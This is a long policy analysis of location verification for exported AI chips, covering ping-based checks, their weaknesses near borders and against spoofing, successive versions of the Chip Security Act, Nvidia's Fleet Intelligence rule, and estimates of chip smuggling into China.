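Because no signal can travel faster than light, an owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than its distance allows. A chip in Shenzhen could reply slowly enough to seem to be in Brazil, but not quickly enough to seem to be in Kuala Lumpur. IAPS therefore recommends a hard limit on reply times. Chips that reply too slowly are not cleared, so adding delay doesn't help a smuggler.

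The guarantee is absolute only if the regulator uses the speed of light in empty space, and that limit is often too cautious to be useful. In the Osaka example, it would show only that the Tokyo chip is within 1,400 km of the landmark. That area includes Shanghai, so the chip would fail even though its location was declared truthfully. After some experiments with real landmarks, IAPS expects such failures in perhaps more than half of cases. The fibre limit would let more truthfully declared chips pass, but it assumes that the signal travelled through fibre. A well-equipped government might have a faster connection, which could make a chip seem somewhat nearer than it is.

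Landmarks can also ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance. The design note proposes a curve that covers about 95 per cent of these measurements. This gives tighter limits, but the remaining pairs of landmarks are farther apart than the curve allows. The curve also needs regular updates, because internet traffic often takes routes that have little to do with geography. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times the distance.

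Some schemes estimate a chip's location by combining readings from several landmarks, and added delay can distort the estimate. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delay moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. In another, false readings from a third of the landmarks moved the estimate by about 700 km. Export enforcement can mostly avoid the problem of added delay, because BIS needs to know only that a chip is outside China, but it still depends on landmarks whose readings have not been falsified. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, since chip companies would have a conflict of interest.

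Timing proves only that whoever holds the key is nearby, so the key must never leave the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die, where it is very small and hard to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might still extract such a key. They propose identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs. It is much less certain that the technique could tell millions of chips apart.

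### Borders, air gaps, warehouses and silence

The ping method is least reliable near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so to show it is not in China, a chip there would have to reply to a landmark in the same city within 0.9 milliseconds by the cautious limit, or 1.4 by the fibre limit. Signing and ordinary network delay alone could take that long. According to the design note, researchers have located computers to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, but both regions have dense networks. The note recommends placing more landmarks near such borders, but hostile agencies can more easily reach and tamper with landmarks near China. Where pings remain too imprecise, owners could install antennas for satellite positioning with authenticated signals.

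Location is easier to check in most of the countries that currently worry BIS. Of the five that it placed under licence in November 2026, only Thailand is near China, and Bangkok is about 800 km from the border. Even by the cautious limit, a landmark in Bangkok could confirm that any chip replying within about 5 milliseconds was outside China.

An air-gapped data centre has no connection to the internet, usually for security reasons, so no ping can reach its chips and somebody has to inspect them in person. Attestation is still useful during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking a powered-on chip for cryptographic proof of its identity, as a stronger check than reading its serial number. Replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme could not provide this proof.

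A chip in a warehouse or a shipping container can't reply either. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the ping method would therefore miss any diversion between export and installation. This gap is serious because in the usual smuggling scheme the importer sends the chips on to China without ever installing them. Pings can reveal such a diversion only when expected replies don't arrive. If a registry recorded where and when each chip was due to start work, BIS would notice that a shipment to Malaysia had not come online after, say, six months, but the smugglers would have had the chips for most of that time.

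Avellar and Grunewald propose another check that works on chips in storage. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. That deadline would leave little time to bring a chip back from another country. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so they would need no new procedure to remove one.

A chip may stop replying because it has broken, or because its owner has sold it, changed a firewall setting or shipped it to China. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The Meta study mentioned earlier found a failure rate of 9 per cent. At those rates, between 450 and 9,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would break and go silent each year. The pattern of silent chips may be more informative than their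 number. Faults tend to be scattered, while smugglers move whole shipments, so several hundred chips going silent in the same week would justify a visit.

To interpret a chip's failure to report its location, BIS would need to know whether the chip had been resold or retired. The design note would require owners to report both. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. This could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Otherwise the duty to report would pass to each new owner, including a smuggler.

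### Satellites, network data, video and inspection

CSET judged each way of locating chips by four criteria. A method should be verifiable, meaning the regulator can confirm the result without taking the owner's word for it. It should also be accurate enough to show a breach, secure enough to make cheating difficult, and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four. The others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

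The table compares the main options. The precision figures for the first three methods come from IAPS.

| Method | Precision | Main weakness | Meets all four criteria, according to CSET | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | About 10 to 1,000 km | Needs a running, connected chip | Yes | High |
| GPS | About 3 to 100 m | Easy to fake; weak signal indoors | No | Not rated |
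| Network-based estimate | About 50 to 500 m in cities | Relies on insecure public networks | No | Not rated |
| Video inspection | The building, if the video is genuine | Staged or synthetic video | No | Medium |
| Returning chips by post | Roughly the country | Replicas and swapped serial numbers | No | High |
| Site inspection | The building | Cost and labour; staged equipment | Yes | High |

GPS is far more precise than a ping, but civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. IAPS describes how researchers at the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course with false signals that its instruments did not detect. Another team faked a location with equipment worth only about $200. The metal and electrical interference in a data centre can also block the real signal.

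Network-based methods infer a chip's location from internet addresses, mobile phone masts or nearby wifi. They are good enough for companies that have little to gain from cheating and much to lose if caught. Smugglers have more to gain, and one researcher fooled such a method for less than $120. A ping might place a chip only to within several hundred kilometres, but it is hard to fake, which matters more for export enforcement than precision.

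Video inspection is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could replace the camera feed with a real-time deepfake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving staff unexpected tasks during a live session, pointing cameras at one another to record tampering, and adding laser scanners of a kind nuclear inspectors use. A cheat would then have to deceive several systems at once. These measures would also make video much more intrusive than a ping, since a camera shows the inside of the data centre.

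Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about returning chips by post. They rate it as highly effective, although they warn that an owner might move a serial number to another chip or send a replica. A method with such weaknesses would fail CSET's test for security. Embassy staff could presumably prevent much of this cheating by powering up the chip and checking its key, but that would take more equipment and training than reading a label.

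Site inspections are the best way to follow up a suspicious reading, but they don't scale well. In CSET's simulations, they never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They also tend to confirm what owners have declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections, which concentrated on particular facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector in Malaysia can find that chips are missing without learning where they went.

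### The H100 prototype and the cost of a system

Avellar and Grunewald reported in September 2026 that a "rudimentary version" of the ping method had worked on Nvidia's H100, but gave no accuracy results. Nvidia has since built the same principle into Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data-centre chips. Delay-based methods predate the debate about AI chips; researchers developed most of them to check where cloud companies store customers' data.

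The industry's public position is more sceptical than the private assurance Representative Foster says Nvidia gave him. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Foster says Nvidia never put its assurance in writing, and the company did not respond to a request to confirm it. "Untested" is fair if it refers to large fleets. A prototype can show that a chip can sign and return a challenge, but not how often chips in permitted locations would fail the check in a fleet of millions.

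Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. It points out that chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque infrastructure, and that a chip's location means little without knowing who uses it. The point about use is right, since a chip in Singapore that a Chinese company rents would pass every location check. But the objection to real-time tracking is weaker against a system that pings each chip occasionally and checks only whether it is outside China.

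Estimates of the cost have risen. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, assuming several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit these figures to the 2024 paper, but that paper's total is much lower.

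The size of the network may explain part of the difference. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. At the 2024 paper's running costs, 500 landmarks would cost $1 million to $3.25 million a year, which reaches only the lower end of the newer range. The rest of the increase must come from more expensive servers or a larger network.

Even the highest figure, $12.5 million, is small compared with the value of the chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The forecasts in the previous section imply that Nvidia will sell about six million chips in 2026, so the cost would be about $2 per chip, or little more than $8 if only a quarter were exported. However, these figures cover only firmware and landmarks. BIS would also have to maintain a registry and investigate suspicious readings, which may be why CSET calls the cost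 "feasible but non-trivial".

### What software can add to chips already sold

To take part in a ping check, a chip needs a protected secret key and the ability to sign a message with it. Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, have both. Intel's service for checking a chip's attestation remotely supports the H100 and the B200 (Intel, 2026). The remaining work for these chips is mostly software. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would take Nvidia much work.

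Nvidia's location feature is an optional update that customers install themselves, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* explains that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than the two previous generations, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and Ampere (which includes the A100 from 2020). In December 2025, Nvidia was still examining options for both older generations. The H100 prototype suggests that an update would work on Hopper, but it is unclear whether one would work on Ampere. IAPS thinks AMD's chips probably have suitable security modules too.

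The uncertainty over Ampere affects relatively little computing power. If sales have grown 2.5-fold every year, chips more than three years old account for only about 6 per cent of the computing power ever sold. Some Ampere chips are newer, but they are much slower than their successors.

Some features need new hardware. Software cannot improve the physical protection of a chip's key, which matters most against a government with a well-equipped laboratory. Satellite positioning would require adding an antenna. A chip that slowed down or stopped working after a failed check might also need new tamper-resistant hardware to keep its owner from disabling the restriction. The design note advises against such restrictions until the system has proved accurate and secure. A stricter scheme like the one Barnett proposes would therefore depend much more on new chips than an ordinary ping check would.

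For the ordinary check, the main advantage of acting before sale is guaranteed participation. Nvidia can install the software and record each chip's identity before the chip leaves its control, and the buyer can agree to a location as a condition of purchase. After the sale, somebody has to persuade the owner to install the update and open the firewall. A large cloud company would probably agree if its future supply depended on it, but a smuggler would not. An update offered next year therefore could not reach chips that had already gone to China. Premise three is right that a check is most reliable when set up before sale, but the software costs about the same to develop either way, and the chips lost through delay would mostly be smuggled ones rather than those in legitimate data centres.

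## What the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own rule require

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate, within a year, a check against diversion for every AI chip exported for use in data centres. The department could choose site audits or company declarations instead of pings. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, so few chips, if any, are likely to have to comply before the second half of 2027. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a narrower rule that will require neoclouds based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates where chips are. This rule will probably take effect before any law does, but it leaves out many of Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia can withdraw it at any time.

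### How the bill changed between May 2025 and June 2026

Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Representative Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, had earlier described a tougher plan to Reuters. It would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. In place of the startup rules, the bill asked only for a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work.

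Lawmakers have since rewritten the main requirement at least three times. The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows the original wording alongside the proposed changes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026. The newest text is from late June, when Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

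| Version | Deadline after enactment | What an exported chip would need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Built-in or added mechanisms that verify its location |
| July 2025 draft | One year | Location verification, which could be a site audit |
| March 2026, House committee | One year | A reliable check for illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | A reliable check for illegal diversion, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |

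The first version required chips to be "outfitted with" location verification. The July draft changed this to "secured by" and listed audits and company certifications among the acceptable methods. Under the July wording, an inspector with a list of serial numbers can secure a chip without anyone adding anything to it.

By March 2026 the check had to show only whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", and no longer had to establish the chip's location. The June text defines such a destination as a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. A server moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission could therefore still pass. This standard suits pings, which can often show that a chip is outside China but not which building it is in. However, it gives BIS less help with smugglers who move chips between third countries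 before sending them on.

The June wording also lets Commerce do less. In the March text, which Rehman quotes, only practicality limited the requirement. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) applies the requirement "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself sends to Congress. Commerce could recommend a strict system, but if it doubted the idea, it could recommend light audits and would then have to require nothing more.

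### What the June 2026 text requires

The amendment covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products. It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres, so gaming GPUs are exempt. It also exempts ordinary central processors and the chips in network switches. Any company's chips would need a check, including AMD's as well as Nvidia's, unless they are inside the United States.

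The requirement applies whenever someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, so it could reach some chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Singapore sold its used H100s to a company in Indonesia after the rule took effect, those chips would need a check even though Nvidia had sold them years earlier. The rule would not cover chips that stayed with their present owners, and smugglers would ignore it.

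Commerce could accept any of four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic declarations by a company that it can account for all its chips
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

The second option suits large American cloud companies. To use it, a company must show that it continuously controls the chips and their operation, repair and disposal. The June text also opens this option to any other organisation that Commerce considers reliable. But the conditions about control mention only American companies and their subsidiaries, so if a foreign company used this option, the main safeguard would be Commerce's judgement.

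Commerce may set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept a yearly declaration from Microsoft for a data centre in Germany but require pings from a small neocloud in Malaysia. This would focus the effort where diversion is most likely. But Commerce could also comply with the law without requiring any pings, so the bill is a weaker guarantee of location tracking than its supporters and critics often suggest.

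Rehman objects that the audits are only "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, so Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case supports this argument. Commerce could order surprise visits under the amendment but does not have to.

Commerce would no longer have to require reports of diversion. Under the July 2025 draft, it had to make licence holders report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering. Under the June 2026 text, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. This duty would be broader in one respect, because a chip's failure to respond could be enough to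 trigger a report. Owners would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, since ordinary faults can also stop a chip from responding.

Commerce could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, though this too is optional. In the July 2025 draft, it could demand the necessary information only from holders of licences or other export authorisations. The June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. Since BIS often loses track of chips after the first sale, a register that draws on all these parties might help more than the choice between pings and audits.

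A violation would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most American export controls, so BIS could use its existing penalties.

### Disabling chips, privacy and later additions

The amendment states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets an outside party disable a device remotely, and geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The same clause covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

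The June wording of the bill makes clear that Congress is not ordering features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. But it does not forbid Commerce to require them, and another part of the clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The wording therefore gives foreign buyers no legal guarantee that American officials will never demand a kill switch. CSIS describes the draft bill as prohibiting such features, which goes further than the June wording does.

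An ordinary ping check would work nearly as well even if Commerce never required hardware changes, because Nvidia's recent chips already contain the necessary keys. But Barnett's stricter scheme, in which a chip must prove its location to work at all, goes well beyond anything the bill requires.

Commerce would also have to study improvements within two years of enactment and then once a year for three more years. Under the original bill, the study would have covered ways of checking what a chip is being used for and of changing how illicitly acquired chips work. The June text omits both and concentrates on preventing tampering, though Commerce may add any other method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The study would have to estimate each method's cost, its effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new security weaknesses, and the cost of defeating the method on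 a large scale.

If the study finds worthwhile improvements, Commerce may require them up to two years later. The July 2025 draft would have obliged Commerce to require any improvements it judged appropriate. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and Commerce used all the time allowed, the first improvements would become mandatory at the end of 2030.

The privacy provisions are mostly instructions to Commerce. When it considers improvements, it must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Its first proposed rules must also explain how the requirement would work in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data. The text doesn't limit how long Commerce could keep location records or which other agencies could see them.

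### Where the bill stands and when chips would have to comply

The annual defence bill is an attractive route for other legislation because Congress passes it nearly every year. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chip Security Act is one of them. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers must agree on a single text.

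The politics became more favourable in the following weeks. On 30 November the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, told reporters that the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this "a significant endorsement". Neither man is reported as singling out the Chip Security Act, and Scott's support concerned restrictions on sales to China. There is also opposition on the right, where Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the defence bill without measures that would harm the AI chip industry.

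Suppose negotiators adopt the June text unchanged and the president signs it on 31 December 2026. Commerce would then have these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and compulsory checks | One year | 31 December 2027 |

Commerce could finish sooner, but it would first have to consult the public, complete its assessment and propose rules. The earliest plausible date for a compulsory check is therefore about the middle of 2027. If the department used all its time, chips would not have to comply until 31 December 2027. The original 180-day deadline would have required compliance by 29 June.

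The extra six months matter because sales are growing quickly. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 61 per cent of 2027's sales will fall in the second half, equal to over 90 per cent of all the computing power sold up to the end of 2026. Many of those chips will stay in the United States, where the bill does not apply, but the proportion is the same for exported chips if exports keep the same share of sales. The delay would give smugglers another six months of larger shipments, although owners of legitimate chips could add a software check later.

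Rehman thinks the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is advancing, and suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) lengthened them. Since they are only upper limits, Rehman suggests that campaigners press Commerce to move faster once the bill passes. The department's leadership matters a great deal because, if the bill passes, the Commerce Secretary will also choose the mechanisms, decide whether to require reports and keep a register, and be able to waive the whole requirement. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

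### The industry's public and private positions

The semiconductor industry publicly argues that the bill would require companies to use technology nobody has shown to work. In March 2026 the SIA called the tracking mandates untested and possibly infeasible. Technology and semiconductor trade associations asked in a letter for years of further review. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, they wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Fund calls this a Catch-22, since companies cannot test a check on worldwide fleets without first deploying it.

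Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November 2026 and considered this more than Nvidia had ever said in public. However, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

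Nvidia was apparently talking about whether it could build the feature, while the trade associations want proof that it works on large fleets, so these statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Foster's account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the bill's success. Newsroom America reports that Foster did not ask Nvidia why it was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

The June text addresses part of the industry's objection. Commerce may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. If pings proved infeasible, it could require audits instead, which no one describes as untested. It could also try pings in one region before requiring them elsewhere. The industry can still object to the cost and to the effect on foreign buyers, but the claim that the bill requires the impossible doesn't fit this version well.

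### Fleet Intelligence, from optional tool to company rule

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for customers who wanted to monitor their GPUs. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a May 2026 Nvidia blog post promoted the service as a way to see all of a customer's GPUs in one place, monitor their health and verify their integrity cryptographically.

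On 30 November, within three weeks of declining to confirm Foster's account, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers" to help combat smuggling and diversion. The bill's supporters had proposed using location software for the same purpose. Nvidia's commitment is better evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection of a conversation. It would also make it difficult for Nvidia to argue, if the bill became law in December, that such checks were infeasible on the date of enactment.

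The tool uses an agent, a small program on the customer's servers that collects readings from the GPUs and central processors, the connections between them, the network, the power supply and the cooling. The agent can read this information but does not change the servers' setup, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it does. The system uses these readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are at an authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

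Converge Digest reports that Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but supports attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity, only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Without attestation, a reading shows that some machine is replying from an approved place, but it is much weaker evidence of which chip is there. The chip's signature is also the main protection against an owner modifying the program, whose code is public. A software update could probably add attestation for Hopper.

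Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". On that description, the neocloud holds the evidence and shows it to BIS during an audit. Nvidia can presumably see the readings too, because it runs Fleet Intelligence as a managed service. Nvidia's description of the rule includes no automatic report to BIS, so if several hundred chips stopped reporting at once, officials might not find out until the next audit.

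The rule's coverage is narrow in three ways.

Fleet Intelligence monitored just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs when Nvidia announced the rule, less than 2 per cent of the roughly six million that the company will sell this year. Nvidia says the number monitored is growing, and the rule should speed up that growth. But the industry is right that nobody has yet run such a system on a worldwide fleet.

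The rule also exempts American neoclouds with data centres abroad, the large American cloud companies, and foreign universities, governments and businesses that run their own chips. Some of these exemptions are sensible. Amazon, for example, has much to lose from diverting chips and little to gain. The rule is well aimed at companies like Megaspeed, the Singaporean neocloud that US officials are investigating. But it does not cover shell companies that send servers on to China without installing them, because a company that never opens a data centre is not a neocloud and its chips never run the software. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which might catch some of these cases.

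Finally, the rule covers only Nvidia's products. A neocloud that disliked it could buy from AMD instead, at least until Congress imposed the same requirement on both.

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller of Nvidia chips with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export licences for South-East Asia added "another hurdle" for honest buyers. His comments suggest that sellers may accept location checks more readily if the checks make licences easier to get. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism, but the text does not guarantee that it would relax them.

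### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and said it was working to strengthen its safeguards. The Fleet Intelligence rule is the main new safeguard that involves checking where chips are.

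His admission contrasts with his earlier position. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites a Bloomberg report whose headline said Huang saw no diversion of chips overseas. Once Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens, it disagrees with the bill's supporters mostly about remedies and who should control them.

Scott's opening statement bears on that disagreement. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), he asks whether such companies could hold sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He also complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Neither Fleet Intelligence's location check nor the bill's main requirement would stop this remote use, because the chips are where they should be. The June text mentions illegally "accessed" chips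 only as part of Commerce's initial assessment, and the compulsory check concerns only diversion.

### The company rule and the bill compared

| | Nvidia's rule | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Nvidia chips at neoclouds based outside the US | Data-centre AI chips from any designer, on export, re-export or transfer abroad |
| Method | Fleet Intelligence | Audits, company declarations, pings or other methods, as Commerce decides |
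| Information for BIS | Evidence for audits | Reports and a register, if Commerce requires them |
| Enforcement | Nvidia's own commercial decisions | Penalties under export-control law |
| Start | Announced on 30 November 2026 | Up to one year after enactment |
| End | Whenever Nvidia chooses | No expiry date, but Commerce may grant a waiver |

The bill has much broader coverage, but Nvidia's rule is more specific about the method. Nvidia's rule requires a foreign neocloud with its chips to run location software, while the bill might only require the neocloud to pass an occasional audit. Commerce could combine the two by accepting Fleet Intelligence as one of its approved mechanisms and requiring something similar from AMD.

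Nvidia can enforce its rule by refusing to supply a neocloud that does not comply. This threat is serious as long as Nvidia's chips are scarce and hard to replace. But Nvidia would lose revenue by carrying it out, and a company that already had all the chips it wanted might not care. BIS can impose legal penalties, though it struggles to apply them to foreign companies that disappear.

Nvidia's rule may also unintentionally increase the company's legal risk. The Senate Banking Committee's letter quotes official guidance that a seller who proceeds despite unresolved warning signs risks having the "knowledge" that makes it liable for later diversion. If Fleet Intelligence showed Nvidia that a customer's chips had stopped reporting and Nvidia sold that customer more, prosecutors would have stronger evidence against it than they usually have now. This gives Nvidia a reason to act on suspicious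 readings, but it might also discourage other chip companies from collecting such readings unless the law requires it.

The bill would be more permanent, although Commerce could waive any part of it. The department would first have to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and conclude that the requirement unduly burdened American competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security. It would also have to show that its existing powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rule. Congress would get a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, up from seven days in the July 2025 draft.

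The waiver in effect addresses the fear that location checks will drive buyers to Chinese suppliers, because Commerce could drop the checks if enough foreign chips reached the market. Given current forecasts of Chinese output, Commerce would find that hard to justify before 2028, so a requirement that began at the end of 2027 should last at least for a while. Nvidia could abandon its own rule without such evidence as soon as a few large customers threatened to buy elsewhere, and its competitors would have a strong incentive to encourage them.

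## What location checks would gain

Location checks would help BIS notice smuggled chips sooner, but they would do nothing about the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which supply roughly twice as much computing power as smuggled ones. The checks could also help monitor a later international agreement on AI. However, an export requirement would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and China would have little reason to trust a system run by the United States. The argument's fourth premise, that location checks would bring lasting gains, holds for smuggling as long as Chinese developers want American chips, although nobody can yet say how large the gain would be. It holds for an agreement only if the system later changes substantially.

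### The scale of smuggling

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar central estimate of 466,000, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Epoch AI made one calculation from chips that leave legitimate supply chains and another from chips on sale in China.

At the supply end, Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and the Singaporean neocloud Megaspeed for 111,000, so the other ten cases make up only about a tenth of the total. Some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers arrived, and anything from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also assumes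 that about 80 per cent of what the allegations describe is accurate, and that investigators have detected about a quarter of all diversion. With middle values for each assumption, the calculation is roughly:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's own model draws each value at random many times, and gives a median of 530,000 with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI thinks it could be from 10 to 80 per cent, and putting those two rates into the sum above gives 1.5 million and 190,000 respectively. The middle value of 25 per cent draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators catch about a quarter and a third of cases respectively, but the rate for chip smuggling could easily be different.

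Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in China. One said companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by 204 to 12,000 chips each a year, then raised the result because some buyers probably arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents. The published estimate of 660,000 combines the two calculations.

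Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The first row of the table compares Epoch AI's figure with one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the second row compares Epoch AI's figure with ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI added the two earlier estimates together for the last row.

| Period | Earlier estimate (chips) | Epoch AI's estimate (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
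| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its resale calculation from CNAS, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three. Trade records provide a more independent check. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and South-East Asian trade data to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and reshipment through South-East Asia.

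Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of it is hidden. If the visible part is about 300,000 H100 equivalents, the total would be 600,000 with 50 per cent hidden and 3 million with 90 per cent hidden. Three million is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of the computing power available to Chinese companies from all sources, so the hidden share is unlikely to be as high as 90 per cent unless many of the allegations are false.

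### What pings would have shown at Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found only about 86,000 of the chips, according to Grunewald's compilation of public evidence on the case. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

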